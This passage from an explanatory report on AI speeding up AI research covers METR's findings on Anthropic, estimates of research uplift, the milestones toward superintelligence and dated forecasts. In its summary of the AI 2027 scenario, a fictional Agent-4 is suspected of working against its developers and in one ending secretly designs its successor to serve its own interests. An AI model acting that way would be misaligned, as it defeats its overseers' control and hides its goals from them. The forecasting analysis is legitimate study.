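The redacted evidence was not decisive either. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. The public therefore has to decide how much weight to give the judgement of people who saw more of the evidence. METR took no payment and, according to Brinsa, had sole control over its methods and conclusions. But it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had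 declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

Because of the redactions, the public evidence supports "somewhere between slightly faster and three times as fast" better than it supports "twice as fast".

### An acceleration, a jump or a late start

A faster average pace over one year can come partly from a single jump. Suppose an index that used to rise 15 points a year has just risen 29. Its steady rate might now be 29 points a year, or it might be 24.5, with a one-time jump of 4.5 points making up the rest. The two cases look almost the same after a year, but progress from then on is slower in the second.

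dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph to test this idea. A jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the points quite well. dprkay accepts that METR's data rule out a jump with no acceleration after it. The unreleased models are the main evidence for a lasting change, but two of them share dates with public models and may be other versions of the same pretrained systems. In that case they add less independent evidence than the number of points suggests.

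Another explanation would attribute much less of the speedup to AI. After METR's assessment came out, nostalgebraist (2024) argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, that Anthropic was repeating what had already happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to reason through problems. Nobody credited coding agents, which were still poor. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when they did so by a similar factor. The same new training method could explain both companies' one-time accelerations.

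This account fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI was the main reason for the faster pace by October 2026, but Anthropic redacted some of the evidence for that judgement. A single change of training method would be a poor explanation for a second rise in Anthropic's pace. A steady pace would not show whether AI was contributing, because ideas get harder to find, so a laboratory needs more and more research to keep up a doubled pace, and AI could be supplying that extra research.

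### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

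For now, AI contributes mostly by helping people. One researcher told METR that the team used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that the team tried far more ideas with AI. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life".

Compute for experiments, like compute for training, could have grown faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Taking this into account, he estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%.

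He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and experimental compute both rose by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. One could also argue that growth in compute should count towards AI's contribution if AI made that growth worthwhile. But it matters whether a speed-up comes from AI directly or from extra compute, because a speed-up that depends on buying more chips for experiments is not self-sustaining.

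### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out in three steps how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra first separates the two factors in effective compute, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, because faster research directly improves only the second. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. If each factor used to contribute half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress must become three times as fast to double the total growth rate. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, it must become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up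 and AI's share of it are both uncertain. This step assumes that AECI tracks effective compute and that growth in training compute did not speed up. METR's findings support the second assumption.

Cotra then uses the Cobb–Douglas formula, with equal weights for labour and experimental compute, to estimate how much more labour faster algorithmic progress would require. If that compute does not grow faster than before, the increase in labour must be the square of the speedup, so progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

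This result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between labour and experiments. If σ is 0.893, one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, a threefold rise would require 4.3 to 10.6 times as much labour, much the same as in Cotra's version. If σ is 0.5, labour alone could not produce a threefold rise, so either σ is higher or something else contributed.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that a doubled pace from extra labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but not bottlenecks that take effect somewhat later, which he had always considered more plausible. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind this finding is redacted.

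Finally, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Under the old trend, growth in staff and chips made up for the rising difficulty. Faster progress reaches the harder problems sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She estimates that after several months the uplift may need to be about tenfold, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

The last adjustment could be much larger or smaller. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year and has been improving 2.5 times as fast for six months. Efficiency is now about 2.3 times as high as it would otherwise have been. If that makes the next improvements 30% harder, research output must be 2.5 × 1.3 = 3.25 times as high, which takes about 10.6 times the labour. But if difficulty rises in step with efficiency, as it would with returns to research of 1, research output must be 5.7 times as high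 and labour about 32 times. Nobody at Anthropic has reported an uplift of that size. So either the returns are better than 1, AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than assumed, or more compute for experiments contributed to it.

The conversion also works in reverse. The table starts from a labour uplift and leaves out the growing difficulty of research. It assumes that algorithms previously supplied half of the growth in effective compute.

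| Labour uplift | Speed of algorithmic progress | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Kwa's central estimate of 2.5, based on code from the second quarter, would multiply the overall pace by 1.3, which is at the bottom of METR's range. The staff's fourfold estimate in March would multiply it by 1.5. These figures fit a doubled pace in October only if the uplift rose quickly in between, AI also helped with work other than coding, or something besides AI contributed.

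Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 times is surprisingly close to the 12 times in the Slack polls. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because METR put little trust in the polls and her figure could easily be several times too high or too low. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, a labour uplift of at most about 4 would be enough to explain AI's share, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. But if the uplift did rise from about 4 in March to 10 in October, each ECI point may now add more than the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, and the loop would be closer to their 15% threshold.

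People also disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own policy. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this condition, and Cotra thinks it already has. However, METR compared the current pace with an average over 19 months, and warned that this period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If it was, a pace twice that average would fall short of the threshold.

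### Research without a clear score

METR's assessment covers tasks with clear goals and answers. Research also requires deciding which questions are worth asking, and the evidence on this is much less favourable to AI.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evaluations on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR had needed new tasks for some time because Mythos Preview could already complete work that takes a person at least 16 hours, close to the longest the old tests could measure. The new collection includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continued to improve exponentially on some abilities but remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

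In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result matters most for a chain of AI systems, because a system that builds its own successor has to be able to test it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised by the poor results and said that a fuller understanding requires much more work.

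These failures are also relevant to Cotra's tenfold uplift. Suppose that 5% of a researcher's work is judgement that AI cannot help with, and that the mix of work stays the same. AI would then have to make the other 95% go 19 times as fast to produce a tenfold uplift. If the share were 10%, a tenfold uplift would be impossible. Researchers can partly avoid this limit by changing how they work. The team that used to skip experiments now tries many more ideas and can be less careful in choosing among them, as long as it has enough computing power.

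Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues, using data OpenAI and Google published about their internal work, that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. By his calculation, METR's trend implied that the best models of September 1 could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work (roughly 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (roughly 9 minutes). He adds that the length of tasks AI could do inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

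The largest ratios compare internal results with the best model of the day. When Naam compares each company's results with an estimate for the same model, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. He estimates the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch index, so part of the remaining difference could come from that conversion.

Real requests can also fail because the task is impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks that staff assign are impossible, a model needs a 94% success rate on the rest to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would look very short even if it handled most feasible tasks well. Adjusting for this could narrow the gap, but it would not explain OpenAI's slow growth since June.

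METR's November assessment addresses only some of these criticisms. It avoids the main faults METR had found in Anthropic's February argument by using benchmark scores, internal records and interviews rather than relying on a survey, and by looking for acceleration well before full automation. It also gives reason to doubt that short task horizons imply slow progress. People can give agents small pieces of work, check the results and try again, so a laboratory can speed up even if its agents rarely finish a long project alone.

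The assessment does not resolve the objection about judgement, since METR itself calls the link between its benchmark results and broader real-world ability uncertain. It also does not meet Naam's demand that Anthropic publish the kind of internal data OpenAI has released, and the redactions strengthen his case. Naam's figures come from OpenAI and Google, while METR measured the pace at Anthropic, so the findings may differ because Anthropic is ahead. To tell whether faster progress on benchmarks carries over into real research, somebody would have to measure both at the same company.

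## Laying out the path from automated coding to superintelligence

AI already speeds up programming far more than it speeds up deciding what to research. Forecasters therefore usually expect it to take over programming first, then the rest of AI research, and only later the work of experts in every other field. The table uses four milestones from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios.

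| Stage | What the AI can do | What people still contribute | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | All the programming at a leading AI company | Research directions, choice of experiments, interpretation of results | AI companies stop hiring programmers, and those who remain manage agents |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI research, better than the best human teams | Goals, permissions, chips, expertise in other fields | The cost of a given level of capability falls much faster, although staff and chips grow as before |
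| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually every cognitive task, at least as well as top experts | Physical work, decisions that people keep for themselves | Expert-level results in fields where answers are slow or hard to check |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Virtually every intellectual task, far better than the best humans | The same, but people can no longer check its reasoning unaided | Working technologies that no human expert can fully explain |

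Most of these signs would appear late if companies kept their best systems to themselves. The first milestone, the Automated Coder, is also hard to see from outside. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a leading company has reached it once it would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The company does not have to act on that preference, so it could reach the milestone without laying anyone off.

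The first two stages differ mainly in research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats this skill as the main driver of any intelligence explosion, because choosing better experiments yields more progress from the same chips, whereas writing code even faster soon adds little.

The model also defines superintelligence (ASI) numerically. An ASI is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This distance is measured in multiples, so if the best researcher gets four times as much from an experiment as the median one, an AI twice as far ahead would get 4 × 4, or 16, times as much as the best researcher. An AI that meets this standard only in AI research is a superintelligent AI researcher, a milestone that usually falls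 between SAR and ASI.

Programming is part of AI research, so by definition research cannot be fully automated before programming is, though both could be fully automated at the same time. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman AI researcher or very close to one. But the definitions do not guarantee that an AI that is superb at AI research will soon match experts in medicine or law. The AI Futures Project calls its own conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

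### AI 2027 as a worked scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents these stages as a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds a series of AI systems, each of which helps to make the next. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

The scenario gives each system a research-speed multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier differs from labour uplift because it covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments. It leaves out growth in computing power, so a multiplier of 3 makes capability rise less than three times as fast.

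| System | Timing relative to Agent-3 | Ability in AI research | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | About a year before | Solves well-specified coding problems but needs careful management | 1.5, later 2 |
| Agent-2 | 2 months before | Nearly matches top experts at running experiments, but has the research taste of a below-average OpenBrain scientist | 3 |
| Agent-3 | – | Superhuman coder | 4, rising to 10 within three months |
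| Agent-4 | 6 months after | Superhuman AI researcher | 50 |
| Agent-5 | 8 months after | Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 in the accompanying forecast |

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much coding as 50,000 copies of the best human programmer working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold, because the rest of the research process becomes the bottleneck.

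OpenBrain then uses its new coders to build training environments that teach research taste. Three months later the multiplier reaches 10, and most of the company's staff can no longer contribute usefully, though research would slow by half without the best researchers. The AIs make another week's worth of progress each night. Capability rises only about five times as fast as usual, because computing power is still growing at its old rate.

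Agent-4 takes over the work of the remaining human researchers. Its 300,000 copies think about 50 times as fast as people, so they are equivalent to 15 million researchers, each better than any human. They raise the multiplier only to 50, because computing power for experiments is scarce. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5.

Outsiders in the story are always behind OpenBrain. The company withholds Agent-2, and the public gets nothing close to Agent-3 until a cheaper version comes out four months after the original. People learn of Agent-4 from a leaked memo in which OpenBrain's researchers warn that it may be working against them. At that point, according to *AI 2027*, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. Somebody watching the labour market would have had little warning that AI was already doing AI research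 better than people.

A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4's interests. The other ending is a slowdown. Salib argues that an AI would hesitate to build a successor with different goals, but this doesn't apply in the first ending because Agent-4 works out how to make its successor share its goals before finishing it.

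### Where the spacing comes from

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the length of each step in two stages. They first guessed how long human researchers would need with a fixed stock of chips and no help from AI. They then divided by the multiplier, which rises exponentially as the step proceeds. If the human-only time is T and the multiplier goes from m₁ to m₂, the step takes:

T × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

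The last column below applies this formula to their central guesses.

| Step | Human-only time | Multiplier | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

So 118 years of human research fit into about ten months, close to their median of one year. The pair acknowledge that the inputs are mostly intuition. For the middle step, their 80% range for the human-only time runs from 2.3 to 380 years, so with the same multipliers the step would take between 13 days and six years. For the last step, the upper end of the human-only range is a million years, which would still take 500 years with a multiplier of 2,000.

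The highest multipliers are also hard to reconcile with a limited supply of experiments. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* considers how AI could reach a 2,500-fold speed-up. It could choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and run them on one twenty-fifth of the computing power. Each of these would be a remarkable achievement, and the speed-up would require something like all of them together.

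The AI Futures Project's later model is more cautious than its 2025 forecast. In that forecast, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The newer model estimates how doubling times would change if only research taste improved, with no extra chips. With median inputs, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in the 2025 forecast.

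AI can still reach superintelligence in the other simulations, because the supply of chips can grow in the model. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Eli Lifland estimated a 30% chance of going from an Automated Coder to ASI within a year and a 60% chance within three.

### Three loops with different delays

AI 2027 relies mainly on better software. Davidson, Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill describe two further loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research done by chip designers such as Nvidia, chip manufacturers such as TSMC, and companies such as ASML that build the machines for printing chips. Better chips then run better AI. In the chip production loop, robots do all the physical work of producing more chips, from mining to building and running factories.

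| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵ times |

The software loop would probably start first, followed by chip technology and then chip production. AI companies know their own work best and can generate the data to automate it, whereas much chip expertise passes from master to apprentice inside other firms. Chip production also needs advanced robots. Each loop would keep running when the next began, so their chances of accelerating combine, as do their limits. Software and chip technology together have a 75% chance of accelerating, and all three loops together have a 90% chance. These figures leave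 out wars, regulation and other human obstacles.

The slowest loop has the best odds because the case for its returns is the strongest. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, provided raw materials don't run short. Any improvement in the robots' design then pushes the loop above the threshold. In chip technology, each doubling of research effort has also produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. The researchers expect AI to achieve fewer doublings, since thinking is only one of the inputs to chip research and the technology is now closer to its limits.

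The limits are much less certain than the delays. For software, the researchers guess that the first AI as able as a top human will need 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses in learning, so matching human efficiency would yield a 100,000-fold gain. They guess that a further ten-millionfold gain might be possible. For chips, they use Landauer's limit, a physical minimum for the energy that ordinary computation consumes. For production, they use the energy available on Earth, and capturing all the sun's output would raise that limit by another factor of a billion.

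Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, the software limit corresponds to 12 years of progress, and the three limits combined correspond to 23. A software explosion could therefore end well before the explosions that follow it use up the room for growth in hardware.

The loops also differ in who would control them. Software improvements can run on existing chips, so power would go to whoever owns the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States and possibly in a single company. An explosion that also needed better chips would give influence to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose firms are essential to the supply chain. One that needed vast new factories would spread power most widely and favour countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. To predict how much influence it will have, a government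 therefore needs to know which loop contributes most to the explosion.

### How many years might fit into one

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early estimate of a software explosion's size. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that hundreds of millions of automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He thought the usual bottlenecks were real but could be overcome. He did not give a probability for each possible size of the explosion.

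In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden concluded that full automation of AI research would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They gave about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means the combined gains that better software and more chips used to produce in a year, although during the explosion all the gains would have to come from software.

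They ran many simulations with random values for three inputs. The first is the initial speed-up in software progress when AI takes over, which they put between 2 and 32 times. The second is the returns to research, which Forethought puts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. The third is the distance to the limits of software, between 6 and 16 tenfold gains in efficiency.

A simplified calculation shows why even the three-year figure does not depend on runaway growth. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year while total effective compute grew tenfold, and full automation makes software progress eight times as fast. If returns are exactly 1, the new pace holds steady and efficiency rises 3⁸-fold, or about 6,600-fold, in a year. That equals 3.8 years of total progress at the old rate. If λ is 1 and returns are 0.7, the pace falls from the start, and efficiency rises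 only 38-fold in the year, which equals 1.6 years of progress. If returns are 1.2, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about eight months, so the outcome depends on the limits of software.

The initial speed-up therefore matters as much as the returns, and it depends on how much a shortage of experiments slows AI researchers down. The AI Futures Project objects instead to the way Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement in AI into an equivalent number of extra workers. It considers research taste a more natural measure. But nobody has good data on how quickly AI's research taste improves, so changing the measure wouldn't remove much of the uncertainty.

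### A burst that fades

If the returns to research stay below 1, full automation leads to the fizzle described earlier, but the initial burst could still be large. In Forethought's "bumpy" scenario, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold before progress slows, and further growth then depends on better chips and new factories. At the recent pace of tenfold a year, a thousandfold gain would take three years.

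A high multiplier can even make the slowdown come sooner. AI 2027 gives the example of a training cost that has been halving every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have taken five to ten years to exhaust the possible savings, AI would exhaust them in 18 to 36 days.

This path and a lasting explosion both begin with the same sharp rise in speed, but they later differ in the time between successive gains. Once AI does nearly all the research, an observer could track how long it takes to halve the computing power needed for a fixed level of capability, holding the stock of chips constant or subtracting the effect of new chips. Halvings that take one month, then three weeks, then two weeks would indicate a lasting acceleration, while halvings that take one month, then six weeks, then nine weeks would indicate a fading burst. Ord's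 last phase, in which growth levels off at a ceiling, would eventually produce the second pattern too, so the measurement is better evidence about the next stretch of the path than about its end.

### Superhuman research without broad ability

A chain could also stop at the second stage in the table, or stay there for years. Chan and colleagues write that AI could become superhuman in areas such as mathematics and computer security long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. The mathematics results of 2026 show how much faster AI can advance in one field than in others.

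In AI 2027 this phase lasts only months. Agent-5 receives no special training outside AI research, but it can quickly surpass top experts by teaching itself from easily obtained material. The last part of the path depends heavily on that assumption, which is more plausible for expertise that people have already written down than for expertise that takes years of running experiments, treating patients or negotiating to acquire.

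Kokotajlo found it especially plausible that current systems are limited by needing far more data than people do and by not continuing to learn from experience as people do. He thought AI might automate most of its own research without overcoming either limit, and that the resulting speed-up would then help researchers overcome both. If he is right, the narrow phase would be short, but it could last a long time if getting systems to learn from little data turns out to be as hard for automated researchers as for human ones.

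A good test would use decisions whose results come in slowly. Researchers could ask successive systems to choose which drug candidates to test in patients or which engineering designs to build, and compare the outcomes with those of experts' choices. On the narrow path, scores in AI research would keep rising steeply while these choices barely improved, whereas on the path to TED-AI the choices would improve too, perhaps after a lag.

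### Slow spread through the economy

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the picture of AI as a potential superintelligence and compare it with electricity and the internet. They mean this as a description of present AI, a forecast and advice on how to treat it. A "normal" technology can still transform society, as those two did, but people and institutions set much of the pace.

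Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion, which forecasts of an explosion tend to merge. According to a review in Jotwell, invention is the creation of a new method, innovation turns it into a useful product, and diffusion is its spread through society. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In consequential and safety-critical fields, Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to trail technical ability by decades because organisations and regulations change slowly. They add that benchmarks measure progress in methods and are a poor guide to economic effects.

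In a later interview that O'Reilly reports, Narayanan said that recursive self-improvement would be no exception to this pattern. As evidence of slow diffusion, he cited Sam Altman's admission that fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users and fewer than 7% of paying users were using its more advanced models on a given day. The figures show that people can leave a better model unused even when they can easily switch to it. But they measure habits, which a company can change by making the better model the default, and they are weaker evidence of slow diffusion in hospitals or courts.

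The pair now publish a newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, where they compare their view with AI 2027, and they plan a book for 2027. Thompson describes their essay as one of the wisest he has read on AI, and cites radiologists, whose jobs once seemed easy to automate but whose employment and wages are still rising. He also asks what happens if the essay is wrong, since writers who disagree with it expect AI that can write its own code to start a chain of systems, each building the next.

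The argument that AI will spread slowly is strong for the economy as a whole but weaker for the software loop, which runs inside a few companies whose staff already use the newest models every day. That loop does not have to wait for other industries to adopt AI. Slow adoption could still limit the revenue available to buy chips for it, and would certainly delay the chip production loop, which needs land, power stations and permits. A fast software loop and slow adoption are therefore compatible over some period. In AI 2027, Agent-4 exists while most of the economy looks much as it did before.

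Medicine and law could change little either because organisations are slow to adopt AI or because its abilities are narrow. A trial in one willing organisation would help tell which. If a hospital reorganises its work around the best available system and gets far better results than its neighbours, the ability exists and adoption is the obstacle. If its results don't improve, the system probably lacks the ability.

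### A deliberate slowdown

People could also decide to make the path longer. The fullest proposal is *AI 2040*, by AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. It describes "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence by ten years. The group recommends the plan but does not predict it, though it considers the plan plausible enough to aim for. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the reasoning as a belief that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready.

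The two governments would agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that each was complying. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* describes the result as a treaty on computing power in place of voluntary promises by laboratories. Such a treaty could work because the chain needs large numbers of chips, which are easier to track than ideas. It would become harder to enforce as algorithms improved, since a forbidden system would then need fewer chips.

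Life would still change quickly under the plan. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan slows the last stages of the path, giving the world an extra decade to absorb what the earlier stages make possible.

The plan's political assumptions are its weakest part. A reader of the announcement objected that the plan requires leaders to accept that a race to superintelligence exists and to build their China policy around it. The reader also thought a government that accepted this would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them private. AI 2027 illustrates another difficulty. Its committee hesitates over Agent-4 when a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and in one ending that short lead keeps the race going. An agreement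 would be easier to reach before either side believed it was about to win.

AI capability would level off under either a deliberate slowdown or a fading burst of progress. In a deliberate slowdown, inspectors would find companies holding back training runs they had the chips and methods to do, and progress would slow at several companies when the rules took effect. In a fading burst, the same companies would be using all their resources but making smaller gains.

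## Putting dates on the path

Forecasts of when AI will reach the stages on this path range from early 2027 to the next century, and some critics decline to give a date. Some of this spread reflects real disagreement, but some arises because forecasters are dating different milestones under different assumptions.

### How to read a forecast

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several things that people call "timelines", including the time until an AI system has some ability, the time until AI changes the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. The same person could therefore predict SAR in 2027 and large economic effects in 2035.

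It also matters whether a date is a median or a most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives AC a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 40% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median, the date by which AC is as likely as not to have arrived, falls in 2029. *AI 2027* used a date close to the year most of its writers considered most likely, and earlier than their medians. Scenarios tend to put events too early if their writers pick the most likely outcome at every step. If each of ten steps independently has a 10% chance of a long delay, each step will probably go smoothly, but the chance of at least one delay is 65%.

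Most forecasts are also conditional. The AI Futures Project stated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its dates assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for regulation and other slowdowns, although some of the forecasters had assumed no slowdowns. A reader who wants an unconditional prediction has to adjust for possible slowdowns. If a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 at full speed, and there is a 20% chance that governments or companies hold development back past that year, the chance falls to 40%.

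Finally, forecasters learn from one another. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that an interview with Paul Christiano had further shortened his timelines. Christiano is well qualified, but anyone who treats the two forecasts as separate evidence counts Christiano's reasoning twice.

### One group's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published the changes to its forecasts more fully than most. In April 2025, *AI 2027* showed AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In December 2025 the project released a new model that put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. Much of the delay came from the project's expectation that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Each update since then has moved the dates earlier.

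| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | AC in late 2029 | AC in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

AI cannot automate all of AI research before it automates coding, so the last row means Lifland moved his date for AC by at least two years in under three months.

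The forecasts are very uncertain, which the medians alone don't show. In August, Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029 and gave AC a 10% chance of arriving after January 2050.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April revision mainly to METR's time horizon. New models had kept to the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Dividing the target by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate, so his judgement of one model accounts for perhaps a third of the revision.

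The group also compares events with its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group later raised this estimate to 75%, and by August put it at 70–90%, depending on what it counted. At 75%, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The uplift from AI lagged far behind the other measures, partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of the uplift at the scenario's start. This weakens the comparison, because uplift drives the later part of the scenario.

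### Extrapolating the uplift from coding

In August, the group's preferred method started from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group subtracts one and assumes the remainder grows exponentially until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder.

Suppose AI now makes programmers 3 times as fast, and an Automated Coder would make them 33 times as fast. This speedup minus one has to rise from 2 to 32, which takes four doublings. That is 16 months if each doubling takes four months, or 24 if each takes six. The table shows the results for other starting points with the same target.

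| Uplift now | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7.3 | 29 months | 44 months |
| 2 | 5 | 20 months | 30 months |
| 3 | 4 | 16 months | 24 months |
| 5 | 3 | 12 months | 18 months |
| 9 | 2 | 8 months | 12 months |

Researchers still dispute which row describes the present. In August, Kokotajlo's central guess for the uplift was 2. He treated 1.04, the low end of a METR experiment, as roughly a lower bound, and also considered the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. To estimate the doubling time, he started with staff surveys in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Adjusting for Claude Mythos Preview being above Anthropic's usual trend lengthened this to three and a half months, and he settled on five, partly out of respect for colleagues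 who expected slower growth. With a target uplift of 20, those inputs give May 2028.

If staff in the surveys always report three times the true extra speed, uplift minus one still doubles at the true rate, but the starting point is too high by 1.6 doublings. If the exaggeration grew as enthusiasm spread, the doubling time is wrong too. The exact target matters less, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds about three and a half months at Kokotajlo's rate.

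The calculation leaves out several effects. The doubling time should shorten as AI takes over the last kinds of coding work and speeds up the research behind better models, and it should lengthen if companies can no longer add chips and staff as quickly. The group's full model includes these effects, which is one reason Kokotajlo's median was six months earlier than the simple answer. Lifland suspects that a shortage of data would cause further delay, and Halstead suspects that unreliable AI behaviour might. Coding uplift also doesn't measure research judgement, so the method can estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive but not when the later stages will.

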